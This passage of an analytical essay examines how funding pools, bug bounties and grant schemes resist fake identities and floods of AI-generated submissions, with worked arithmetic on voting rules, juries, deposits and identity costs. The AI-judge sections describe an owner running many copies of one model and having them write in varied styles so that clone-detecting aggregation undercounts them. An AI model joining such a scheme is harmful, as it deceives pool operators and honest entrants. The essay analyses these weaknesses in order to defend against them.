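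*the smaller of 1 and ½ + c × lead*.

Suppose winning is worth $1,000 to each voter and an extra identity costs $50, so *c* is 0.05. A one-vote lead gives a 55 percent chance of winning, and a ten-vote lead makes winning certain. Another vote raises the chance of winning by at most five percentage points, so it is worth at most $50, the cost of the extra identity.

In a large electorate, the lead is nearly always more than ten votes, so the rule nearly always follows the majority. If voters are equally likely to favour either option, the rule overrides the majority about 18 percent of the time with 101 voters, but only about 2 percent of the time with 10,001. Wagman and Conitzer prove that this figure approaches zero as the electorate grows. They later extended the approach to other kinds of identity cost (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014).

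A pool operator has to set *c* for whoever has the most to gain relative to the price of an identity. If a project's owner would receive $10,000 and identities still cost $50, only a lead of 100 votes can safely settle the matter. In general, that lead is

*value of winning ÷ (2 × identity cost)*.

The guarantee also fails if voters can share the cost of an extra identity. In the $1,000 example, two supporters of a tied option could pay $25 each for one more vote, which would raise the option's chance of winning by five points, worth $50 to each of them. To prevent this, a rule has to make each extra vote count for less as the number of supporters grows. Under Wagman and Conitzer's best rule of this kind, an option that leads by 100 votes to 50 has only a 53.5 percent chance of winning.

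They also found that larger electorates don't solve this problem. When *c* is 0.1 and each voter's chance of favouring A is between one-third and two-thirds, the group-proof rule ends up picking the less popular option at least 40 percent of the time as the electorate grows. A neighbourhood choosing between two parks could easily contain such groups, because everyone who wants the same park benefits from the same fake ballots.

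### Drawing voters from a verified list

An operator can draw a jury at random from a list on which each person appears once, instead of counting the votes of everyone who turns up. This protects against a small group that votes in much greater numbers than everyone else.

Suppose the list has 10,000 people, 300 of whom want to direct the money to one project. If all 300 take part in an open vote but only 2 percent of the others do, the group casts 300 of the 494 votes. A jury of 101 people drawn at random from the list would include about three people from the group.

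That advantage disappears if most people decline to serve. If the others accept at the same 2 percent rate and the operator keeps drawing until the jury is full, the group will again have about 61 percent of the seats. Paying jurors for their time may therefore reduce the group's share more than enlarging the list would.

Random selection can't correct a list that contains fake names. An owner who adds 10,000 fake names to 10,000 real ones will get half the seats on average. Verification also can't stop an owner from getting friends to enter on their behalf, a tactic that Pan and colleagues mention.

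Larger juries help as long as the owner controls a minority of the list. With 40 percent of the names, an owner would hold a majority on about 25 percent of 11-person juries but only 2 percent of 101-person juries. With 60 percent, the larger jury raises the owner's chance of a majority from 75 to 98 percent. Small risks also add up over repeated payouts. An owner with 20 percent of the names has a 1.2 percent chance of controlling any given 11-person jury, but about an even chance of controlling at least one jury over five years of monthly payouts.

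A jury makes bribery harder before the draw, because the briber doesn't know whom to pay, but easier afterwards, because 51 people can decide the result. The operator should therefore keep the jurors' names private, leave little time between the draw and the vote, and use secret ballots.

None of this makes the jurors' opinions independent. If all 101 ask the same AI model which project deserves the money and vote as it recommends, the operator is paying for votes that all come from one model.

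### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An operator might replace the jury with AI models from several companies, which might seem unlikely to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on short language-reasoning problems. Each problem had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

The number of independent judges that a panel is worth depends on how often its members are wrong about the same things. For *n* judges, Kohli estimates it as

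*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*,

where ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is zero when their errors are unrelated and one when they always fail together. In the main test ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges the operator added, the total could never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 problems. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such failure would have been expected. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9 percent of the time. The full panel scored 72.0 percent, barely more than its best member's 71.8 percent, and on two other sets of problems the best member beat the panel. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

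Some of the problems were ambiguous enough to divide people, so a shared "error" may sometimes have been a reasonable reading. But Kohli found a similar lack of independence when models chose the better of two answers, which is closer to judging a contest. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate shared errors.

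Using models from different families still helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed every individual judge. An operator who can afford three judges should therefore pick three good models from different families rather than run one model with three prompts.

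### Why the reports can't settle it

Judges can also depend on the same evidence. If five agents recommend a piece of software, their agreement is strong evidence when each has installed and tested it, but may be worth little more than one recommendation when all five have only read the developer's description. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth to the reports already received. Even an honest agent with a different owner from the others can submit such a report.

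Bara proves that an operator can't always tell from the reports alone whether they come from independent judges or are copies. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and a judge is right 70 percent of the time. One favourable report makes it 70 percent likely that the project is good. A second favourable report raises that to 84.5 percent if it comes from an equally accurate, independent judge, but leaves it at 70 percent if it is a copy. The operator sees the same two reports in both cases, so any single estimate will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

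Bara then had a small language model estimate fictional companies' revenue from short memos, and combined its estimates as if they were independent. The combined estimate came with a range meant to contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. The range did so 94 percent of the time with one estimate, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the extra estimates narrowed the range without adding evidence. Treating the estimates as independent worked well when 16 of them came from 16 separate memos about the same company.

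Knowing which reports shared a memo solved most of the problem, but the model also tended to make the same errors each time it read a given memo, with an error correlation of 0.72. Once Bara also allowed for that, the ranges contained the true value about 94 to 95 percent of the time.

Grouping reports by similar wording worked badly. Rewording the explanations without changing the estimates changed the average number of groups the software found by 1.4, while increasing the number of original memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara used deliberately artificial rewording and tested one model on one kind of task, so the result doesn't establish how often such software fails in ordinary use. But an owner of AI judges could easily ask each one to write in a different style.

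### One hundred copies against five reviewers

Clone-robust aggregation limits the influence of copies without the need to accuse anyone of cheating. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) presents a version for online news feeds. This version extends the method in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), by two of the same researchers, to any measure of how far apart two items are.

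In the simplest case, each group of identical items gets the same total weight, which its members share. To handle near-copies, the method links all items closer together than a given distance. Items with the same links form a group, and every group gets equal weight. The method repeats this for every distance up to a chosen limit and averages the weights. Berriaud and colleagues prove that this caps an attacker's total influence at a level that doesn't depend on the number of copies, though the cap rises if the copies are more varied.

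Suppose a $10,000 pool pays two projects in proportion to the judges' votes. One hundred copies of a model vote for project A, and five independent reviewers vote for project B. If each copy and each reviewer gets one vote, A gets $9,524. If the operator instead treats the copies as one voter and the reviewers as five, A gets one of six votes, or $1,667.

The operator could instead apply Kohli's formula, which allows for differences between the copies' errors. This table assumes that the five reviewers' errors are unrelated.

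| How the operator counts the copies | Votes for A | Votes for B | A receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 100 | 5 | $9,524 |
| One group of clones | 1 | 5 | $1,667 |
| Error correlation of 0.72 | 1.4 | 5 | $2,167 |
| Error correlation of 0.39 | 2.5 | 5 | $3,355 |
| Error correlation of 0.10 | 9.2 | 5 | $6,473 |

The copies outvote the reviewers only if their error correlation is below about 0.19. Kohli and *SynthAVE* report higher correlations in their main measurements even between models from different families, so a correlation this low would be surprising among copies of one model.

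Even after reducing the copies to one vote, an operator who wants the most accurate decision needs to know how good the judges are as well as how many are independent. If the model is right 99 percent of the time and each of the five reviewers only 60 percent, the model's single opinion is better evidence than all five of theirs. If each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, the reviewers' combined opinion should prevail.

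Clone-robust weights also depend on what the operator measures. If A's owner has the copies write in 20 styles that the method treats as unrelated, the method will count 25 groups, and A will get $8,000. Grouping judges by owner and underlying model is safer than grouping them by wording, but an operator can be sure of a judge's owner and model only when it runs the judge itself.

### When people agree for good reasons

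Discounting similar votes can take weight away from people who reached the same conclusion independently. In the example, the five reviewers might all have tested project B and written nearly identical reports. A method that compares the reports would count the five as one vote. Each project would then have one vote, and A would get $5,000.

Berriaud and colleagues accept this objection. They simulated a feed of 26 posts, including six similar ones from independent users, and then added a campaign of 20 variants of another post. The method cut the campaign's share from nearly half the feed to that of a few ordinary posts, but it also discounted the six independent users. They conclude that any method of this kind will penalise real agreement that looks the same as copying.

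If a vote is meant to measure what people want, the objection seems decisive. A thousand verified residents who all want a playground are entitled to a thousand votes, even if they got the idea from the same leaflet. The operator should discount votes from extra identities that belong to one owner, but not the votes of people who agree.

The case for discounting is stronger when judges are supposed to establish a fact, such as whether a program works, because it then matters whether they have separate evidence and make separate mistakes. An operator can measure the mistakes by mixing in some entries whose quality it already knows. It can then give less weight to judges who keep failing on the same entries, without penalizing judges for agreeing on the right answers. This is essentially how Kohli measured dependence.

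Judges' sources of evidence are harder to check, because a judge who gets more weight for independence has a reason to hide a shared source. Bara leaves open how to make judges report their sources truthfully. An operator can avoid relying on their word by assigning each judge different evidence and recording each verdict before the judges see one another's. For example, one judge could run the program, another read the code and a third interview users.

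## Bounties and grant applications when checking costs more than submitting

Fake accounts are less useful against a pool that pays only for work a reviewer has accepted, because submitting a false bug report from a hundred accounts doesn't make it true. But such a pool tends to run out of reviewers' time before money, because experts may need hours to check a single report.

### Why the hours run out first

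Suppose a programme receives *N* reports, a fraction *p* of them are valid, each takes *h* hours to check, and each valid one earns a bounty *B*. The programme pays out *pNB*, and its reviewers work *Nh* hours. A worthless report adds nothing to the payout but still uses up *h* hours, so finding one valid report takes

*h/p* hours.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. At four hours per report, finding a valid one takes about 27 hours if 15 percent are valid and 80 hours if 5 percent are. If the reviewers' time is worth $50 an hour, those 80 hours cost $4,000, more than three times curl's average bounty of about $1,100.

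Volunteers don't have more time when more reports arrive. Stenberg noted that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl. If each report takes four hours to check, a team with 20 hours a week can check five. If eight arrive every week, as they did in one week at curl, the backlog grows to 156 reports in a year, more than seven months of work for that team.

### How curl's bounty ended

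curl started its bounty in 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine security problems, and Stenberg had considered it a success. But only about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be valid, compared with roughly 15 percent in 2024. About a fifth were obviously AI-generated junk. Stenberg suspected that AI had also written many of the other bad ones.

Stenberg's weekly letter *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026* gives a total of 181 reports for 2025, up from 86 in 2024. If the 5 percent rate held all year, about nine of the 2025 reports were valid, down from about 13 in 2024.

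Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* wrote that seven reports had arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker could exploit. The project had already received 20 reports that year. It ended the bounty at the end of January to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, and hoped people would still report real vulnerabilities without pay.

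Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, said that fewer reports were coming in, but this early result was hard to interpret because curl had also moved from HackerOne, which handles bounties for many organisations, to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Some AI-generated junk had arrived there too. In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without a reward.

### Better reports and a heavier load

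Junk reports then largely stopped, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg's account from April. Almost every report now involved AI, but 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, and many more described ordinary bugs. Reports arrived about twice as fast as in 2025.

Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain most of this improvement. Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had seen the same trend, and people from more than two dozen, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had. The poll was informal, but better AI tools would explain why so many projects noticed the change at about the same time.

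By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Good reports also create more work than bad ones, because someone has to patch the vulnerability, find out when it first appeared and explain it to users. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on this, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

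The project refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026. Since 26 October it has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. But attackers can also read about these flaws before users have a fix.

### Flaws reported faster than maintainers fix them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's AI models to look for flaws in widely used software, created a similar backlog across hundreds of projects. On 2 November, the company's public ledger listed 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and that were still open, and only 217 that were fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

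Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count of fixes on its own dashboard, but maintainers had still patched only 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about one in eight. The ledger may lag behind the dashboard because Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends.

The figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, which is openly critical of the project. Its analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also shows that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries in the eight weeks before 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Many reports were therefore too new for anyone to have fixed them. But duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period, so delay wastes effort because several people find the same flaw.

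Anthropic also struggled to check its own findings. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It then launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects, which moves much of the checking to them.

curl signed up and received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. Anthropic says that outside security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, which sounds incompatible with curl's 11 percent. But Anthropic's figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. By a similarly generous standard, 91 percent of the reports to curl were correct. A programme that doesn't define "valid" can therefore attract a flood of true reports that it never meant to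 pay for.

### The arithmetic of a refundable deposit

With a refundable deposit, the sender pays *D* with each report and gets it back only if the report is valid. If a report costs *c* to produce, the expected profit is

*pB − (1 − p)D − c*.

If AI makes *c* negligible, reporting stops being profitable when

*D > pB ÷ (1 − p)*.

For a $500 bounty and a 5 percent chance of success, that is $25 divided by 0.95, or about $26. The deposit has to rise quickly as reports improve:

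| Chance of being paid | Deposit that removes the profit from a $500 bounty |
|---|---|
| 1% | $5 |
| 5% | $26 |
| 15% | $88 |
| 50% | $500 |
| 80% | $2,000 |

It also has to rise with the bounty. At a 5 percent chance of success, a $10,000 bounty needs a deposit of about $526.

The chance of being paid depends on the reviewers as well as the report. If tired reviewers accept one worthless report in 20, a sender who invents every report would still profit despite a $20 deposit.

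The operator can use the cost of checking to set the deposit. Suppose a real flaw is worth $2,000 to a project, checking a report costs $200, and the bounty is $500. The project gains $1,500 from each valid report before the cost of checking, so a report is worth reading only if its chance of being valid is at least 13.3 percent. A deposit of about $77 deters reports below that level. This calculation ignores any money the project makes from lost deposits.

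All of this assumes that senders know their chances. Stenberg thought many people who sent bad reports believed they were helping. Someone who wrongly believes that a report has a 50 percent chance will risk $77. That person would still learn faster with a deposit than with a free submission form, because each mistake would cost money.

curl considered charging a refundable fee but didn't adopt one. Stenberg thought it would be hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money. A deposit also shuts out people who have no spare cash or can't easily send money abroad, even if they have found a serious flaw.

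### What a wrong rejection costs

A small deposit costs an honest researcher little on average. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject one real flaw in ten. A researcher who reports a real flaw expects $450 from a $500 bounty without a deposit, and about $447 with a $26 deposit. But a wrong rejection still costs the researcher $526, the bounty plus the deposit, and someone who submits one report a year can't spread that loss over many successes.

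Large deposits are more harmful. If the same researcher spent $400 worth of time on the report, the expected profit would be $50 without a deposit and about $47 with a $26 deposit. A $500 deposit, the amount needed to deter guesses with a 50 percent chance of success, would eliminate the profit.

A sender's average loss also depends on which reports earn a refund. Before the scanner's reports arrived, about 43 percent of curl's 2026 reports described ordinary bugs. If 15 percent describe vulnerabilities and only those earn a refund, a typical sender loses $26 on 85 percent of reports, an average of about $22 per report. If any real bug earns a refund, the average loss falls to about $11. Refunding reports of any real bug is fairer to people who help the project, but it does less to discourage them from calling every bug a vulnerability.

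Operators shouldn't keep lost deposits, because a programme that wrongly rejects a valid report already saves the $500 bounty and would also gain the $26 deposit. It could give the deposits to an unrelated charity, pay reviewers the same for every verdict, and let someone else hear appeals. But each appeal takes up some of the time the deposit was meant to save.

### Limits on each applicant

Grant makers have long received more good applications than they can fund, and AI makes it much easier to write a plausible one. In response, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has limited each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) to six applications a year since September 2025. NIH said AI tools might have helped some researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants'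 original ideas.

The limit of six applications a year probably reduces extreme cases more than it reduces the total number of applications. NIH noted that relatively few researchers had averaged more than six a year. If 990 researchers submit two each and ten submit 40 each, the total is 2,380. The limit cuts that to 2,040, or by 14 percent. If AI then leads the 990 to submit four each, the total rises to 4,020 without anyone breaking the limit.

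NIH can enforce its limit because applications name a researcher and usually come through a university. A bounty programme that accepts reports from pseudonyms has no such check. Even a well-enforced limit lets a person submit six bad ideas and blocks a seventh idea even if it is good.

*Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Apple limited how many bug reports a researcher can have open at once. Under such a limit, researchers can submit more when reviews are faster. If a researcher can have five reports open and each review takes 30 days, the researcher can send about 60 a year. If the queue grows and reviews take 90 days, the number falls to about 20. The limit also gives researchers a reason to send their best findings first. But a careful researcher may have to delay reporting a serious flaw because Apple is slow to close earlier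 reports, and Ticong notes concern about delays to credible reports.

Large submitters can also limit their own submissions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy says the company tries to agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before it sends a project many findings. This helps when the submitter wants to keep maintainers' goodwill, but an anonymous bounty hunter has less reason to wait when someone else might claim the reward first.

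### Track records and working proofs

A reputation gate admits people whose earlier reports were useful. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes a score for this called "signal", which is based on the past 365 days. Programmes can set a minimum signal anywhere from −1 to 7. Researchers below the minimum get three trial reports, shared across all the programmes they don't qualify for. If they use all three without success, they have to wait 90 days.

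An account that never sends anything useful can therefore submit about 12 trial reports a year, but someone with 100 new accounts could send 300 at once. Stenberg complained in 2025 that a banned newcomer could create another account the next week.

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, received more than 30 vulnerability reports in a month over the winter holidays and set a minimum signal of 1, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). At first newcomers could still submit a few reports, but on 19 February the project stopped accepting their reports through HackerOne and told them to contact its security volunteers on Slack, a messaging service. Real newcomers now have to persuade a volunteer to talk to them, which may deter a few good researchers along with the bad ones.

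GitHub adopted a less strict version of this approach in July, when it split its bug bounty into public and private schemes, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

Requiring a working proof is fairer to newcomers because it tests the report instead of the person. The sender supplies a program that triggers the flaw, and the reviewer runs it in an isolated environment. If fully checking a report takes four hours, checking 100 takes 400 hours. If reviewers first spend 15 minutes running each proof and 80 fail, only 20 reports need the full check, and the total falls to 105 hours.

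Google now prefers short bug reports that contain little more than a proof, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). It has cut some individual rewards but expects to pay out more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Google began asking for stronger proof in its separate programme for open-source software in March, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

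Even so, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, likewise attributes the freeze to overwhelmed reviewers.

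A proof shows that a program does something, but a person may still have to decide whether it matters. The scanner's reports to curl came with proofs, yet most described bugs that were unlikely to affect anyone. Requiring a proof also excludes people who notice a real flaw but can't write a program to trigger it, and some flaws are too dangerous to demonstrate on a live system. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments and now asks for screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. An honest amateur can supply a screenshot more easily than a program, but screenshots are also much easier to fake.

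### Letting software read first

An automated first review is most useful when nearly all submissions are invalid. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports that take four hours each to check, and it uses software that rejects 90 percent of invalid reports but also 10 percent of valid ones.

| Share of reports that are valid | Reports left to read | Hours saved | Valid reports lost | Hours saved per valid report lost |
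|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 3,440 | 5 | 688 |
| 15% | 220 | 3,120 | 15 | 208 |
| 60% | 580 | 1,680 | 60 | 28 |

The software is equally accurate in all three cases, but it saves 688 hours for each real flaw it rejects when 5 percent of reports are valid, and only 28 hours when 60 percent are. Losing a real flaw to save 688 hours may be worthwhile. An operator who installed such a filter in 2025, when junk reports were common, should therefore have tested it again once reports improved in 2026.

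curl's experience suggests that AI is better at spotting faulty code than at judging whether the fault is dangerous. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to examine curl. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one, as Stenberg explains. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered. The report also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, and almost all of those seemed to be real.

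This makes it safer to use software to order the queue than to reject reports. The software could check whether the proof runs, look for duplicates and put the most serious claims first. People could then read a random sample of the low-ranked reports to find out what the software misses. Senders will still adapt, because anyone with access to a similar model can revise a report until that model rates it highly.

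### Drawing lots

Funders can also save time by not ranking applications that are all good enough. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery among acceptable applications for some of its grants since 2013, and the British Academy began doing the same for its small research grants in 2022.

This kind of lottery saves the work of ranking, but reviewers still have to read every application to decide which ones are acceptable. It also rewards people for submitting more applications. If 100 applicants submit one acceptable application each for ten grants, each has a 10 percent chance of winning. If one of them submits ten acceptable applications instead, that person can expect to win about 0.92 grants instead of 0.1. The funder should therefore enter each person in the draw only once, and a funder who can't tell applicants apart shouldn't use a lottery.

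A funder whose reviewers can't read every application could choose at random which ones they read. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 50 grants and the reviewers have time for 200 applications. If 60 percent of applications are good, a random 200 will include about 120 good ones, more than enough. If only 5 percent are good, the reviewers will find about ten, and the other 40 grants will go unawarded or to poor projects. Lotteries therefore work well when most applications are good, which is when automated rejection works worst.

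A lottery is much less suitable for bug reports than for grant applications. A funder needs only 50 good projects, so another good project can replace one that loses the draw. A software project needs to hear about every serious flaw, because any it misses stay in the program. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in curl that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Other reports would not have made up for losing that one in a lottery.

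### Paying for repairs instead of discoveries

Removing the reward excludes people who look for flaws for a living, but it hasn't stopped reports to curl. According to Stenberg, by November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost all of them after the bounty closed. That is as many as it had paid for between 2019 and July 2025. At the old average award, the 2026 flaws would have cost about $90,000. Many were minor and might have earned less, but the comparison suggests that a flood of good reports can use up a bounty's money as well as its reviewers' time.

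The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by several software companies, also stopped accepting submissions in March 2026. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80 percent going to people who found flaws and 20 percent to repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne, which runs the fund, said AI had changed the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them. The pause ended rewards at Node.js, which has no bounty budget of its own, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Node.js volunteers still handle reports, but the project no longer pays researchers for them.

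The choice of remedy depends on whether the problem is worthless entries or an honest flood:

| Remedy | Whom it mainly excludes | Does it help if most entries are good? |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | People with little cash or uncertain findings | Hardly, because most senders get it back |
| Limit per person | People with many good entries | Yes, if extra identities are hard to get |
| Reputation gate | Newcomers | Only by turning away good entrants |
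| Working proof | People who can't demonstrate a real flaw | It speeds up checking but not repairs |
| Automated rejection | People whose good entries look unusual | Less, because it loses more good entries |
| Lottery | Good applicants who are unlucky | Yes for grants, but not for serious flaws |
| No reward | People who need the income | It saves money, but reports may keep coming |

Organizers of a bounty program with money left over could spend it on reviewers and repairs. At $50 an hour, the $90,000 that curl might have paid in bounties for its 2026 flaws would cover 1,800 hours of review, enough for 450 four-hour checks. That is about a year's worth of reports at the rate curl received them in May. Fixing the flaws would cost extra, and Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers.

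## Setting the cost of an identity for people and for AI agents

Limiting reports per person, or giving each person one lottery ticket or one vote, fails if an owner can cheaply get more identities. The operator usually knows what signing up costs an honest newcomer, but an attacker who wants a thousand identities will look for the cheapest source. The attacker may forge, steal or buy identities, or pay real people for the use of theirs.

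### The attacker pays the lowest price

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, an essay about systems that try to admit each person only once, argues that people will get extra identities whenever those are worth more than they cost. The cost that matters is

*the lowest of the official price, the price of a forgery, the price of a bought account and the price of a rented one*.

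Suppose an extra identity earns $30 a month in a large pool, even though the pool's rules admit each human only once. If strangers will rent out their identities for $10 a month, an owner makes $20 a month on each. A stricter sign-up check makes no difference unless it also raises the rental price.

Buying an account can be cheaper than renting one because the buyer pays once and can use it for months. A $30 account that works for a year costs $2.50 a month. If the operator checks every month that the original person is still in control, the buyer needs either a new account each month or the seller's continued help, which makes buying much like renting.

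The essay also warns that everyone who relies on the same credential shares its protection. Suppose ten pools accept a credential that costs $50 on the black market, and an extra identity gains $10 in each. Buying the credential to attack one pool would lose money, but using it in all ten would return $100. Each new pool that accepts the credential increases the profit from abuse, while the attacker's cost stays the same. An operator who compares the black-market price only with the gain from its own pool will therefore overestimate the pool's safety.

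### Fees, stakes and computing work

The simplest identity cost is an entry fee, which an honest newcomer pays once and an attacker pays for every identity. Paying it reveals little beyond a payment record. In an equal-share pool, however, a fee high enough to stop attackers from splitting into many identities takes nearly all of an honest entrant's share.

Putting the fees back into the pool cancels their effect. Suppose 100 entrants share $10,000 equally and each pays a $98 fee into the pool. Each receives $198, which leaves $100 after the fee. An owner who adds a second identity receives two shares of about $197 and pays $196 in fees, which leaves $198. Both amounts are the same as they would be without a fee. The operator therefore has to spend the fees on something else, such as reviewers.

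A stake is money that an owner gets back on leaving, unless the operator catches them cheating. Its monthly cost is

*stake × (monthly cost of tying up the money + monthly chance of losing it)*.

Suppose the stake is $100 and tying up money costs 1 percent a month. Each month the operator catches 20 percent of fake identities and wrongly punishes 0.5 percent of honest ones, taking the whole stake each time. A fake then costs its owner an average of $21 a month, while an honest identity costs $1.50. If the operator catches only 2 percent of fakes, a fake costs $3 a month, so a stake does little to deter fakes when the operator seldom catches them. A stake preserves privacy about as well as a fee does, but a newcomer has to put up the $100 on the first day.

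An operator can instead make each newcomer's computer solve a puzzle. This reveals nothing about the owner, but it favours anyone with fast machines. Suppose a phone takes an hour to solve the puzzle, and a server that rents for $2 an hour solves 50 in that time. An attacker who rents the server pays 4 cents per identity. To raise that to $10, the operator would need a puzzle that takes the phone 250 hours.

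Puzzles meant for people, such as the picture and text tests (CAPTCHAs) that websites use to block bots, are no better. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per thousand. Programs can now solve them too.

### Waiting and vouching

Some pools admit only accounts that have existed for several months. An attacker can open a thousand accounts today and wait. If keeping an account active costs 5 cents a month, a six-month wait adds 30 cents to the cost of each one. An honest newcomer who would have earned $30 a month loses $180 over the same period.

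A cut-off date works better if it falls before the operator announced the pool, because nobody could have opened accounts in preparation. But this works only once, since attackers can prepare for the next round. Age requirements also push people to keep a single long-lived account, which makes their activity easier to link.

Other systems rely on existing members to vouch for newcomers. BrightID and Proof of Humanity, two registers of people for use on blockchains, use social ties in this way, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025). A well-connected newcomer can get vouched for with almost no effort, but vouching shuts out people who know no members and reveals who knows whom.

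Limits on vouching slow an attacker down, but identities can still multiply quickly. If each member can sponsor one newcomer a month, an owner who starts with one identity can have 1,024 after ten months. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests letting sponsors and newcomers seize each other's deposits. This would make it risky to sponsor hired strangers, but it wouldn't deter an owner who controls both accounts.

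Ford (2020) points out in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that interviews held one at a time have the same weakness as Douceur's computer puzzles, because one person can come back later under another name. If an interview takes half an hour, someone able to pass it under any name could collect 320 identities in a 160-hour working month. Ford prefers "pseudonym parties", where everyone attends a physical event at the same time and leaves with one anonymous token each. Nobody can be in two places at once, but an attacker can still hire people to attend.

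### Government documents

Checking passports or identity cards takes most honest newcomers a few minutes, if they have papers. The check is less of an obstacle to attackers than it appears. Ford notes in *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society* (2020) that fake identity documents are neither very difficult nor very expensive to get, and that a central database of documents becomes a prime target for hackers.

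Both problems have since grown. In 2026, 153 million driver's licences went on sale after a breach at an identity verification company, according to *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* (Torpey, 2026). Someone who buys one may be able to join a pool under a real person's name, and that person may then find that the pool already has a member with their name.

Torpey's article also describes how document checks can expose accounts. At Polymarket's US betting service, a person who tried to open an account with an existing customer's stolen details reportedly got access to that customer's account. The attack affected nearly 500 people. An operator that accepts documents as evidence that a person exists should not also let them unlock an existing account.

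### World ID and the resale of accounts

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, uses an eye scan instead of documents. A spherical camera called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and World issues a credential called a World ID if the person doesn't already have one. When the holder joins a service, the service receives a code that is always the same for that person, so it can refuse a second account. Each service receives a different code, so two services can't use the codes to tell that they share a user.

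World says it has verified about 18 million people, according to Porcelli. That is roughly 0.2 percent of humanity, so a pool open only to them would shut out almost everyone. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that full verification still requires visiting an Orb. This is easy for people who live near one, but others may have to travel a long way.

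A black market in World's credentials appeared before the project launched its digital currency. In May 2023 a Chinese news site reported that people in China, where nobody could sign up, were paying as little as $30 for scans taken in Cambodia and Africa, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). The project, then called Worldcoin, acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which a buyer had paid someone to sign up and received the credential in their place. The known cases were a tiny fraction of the 1.7 million sign-ups at the time, but a few hundred identities are enough for an attacker to take over a small matching round.

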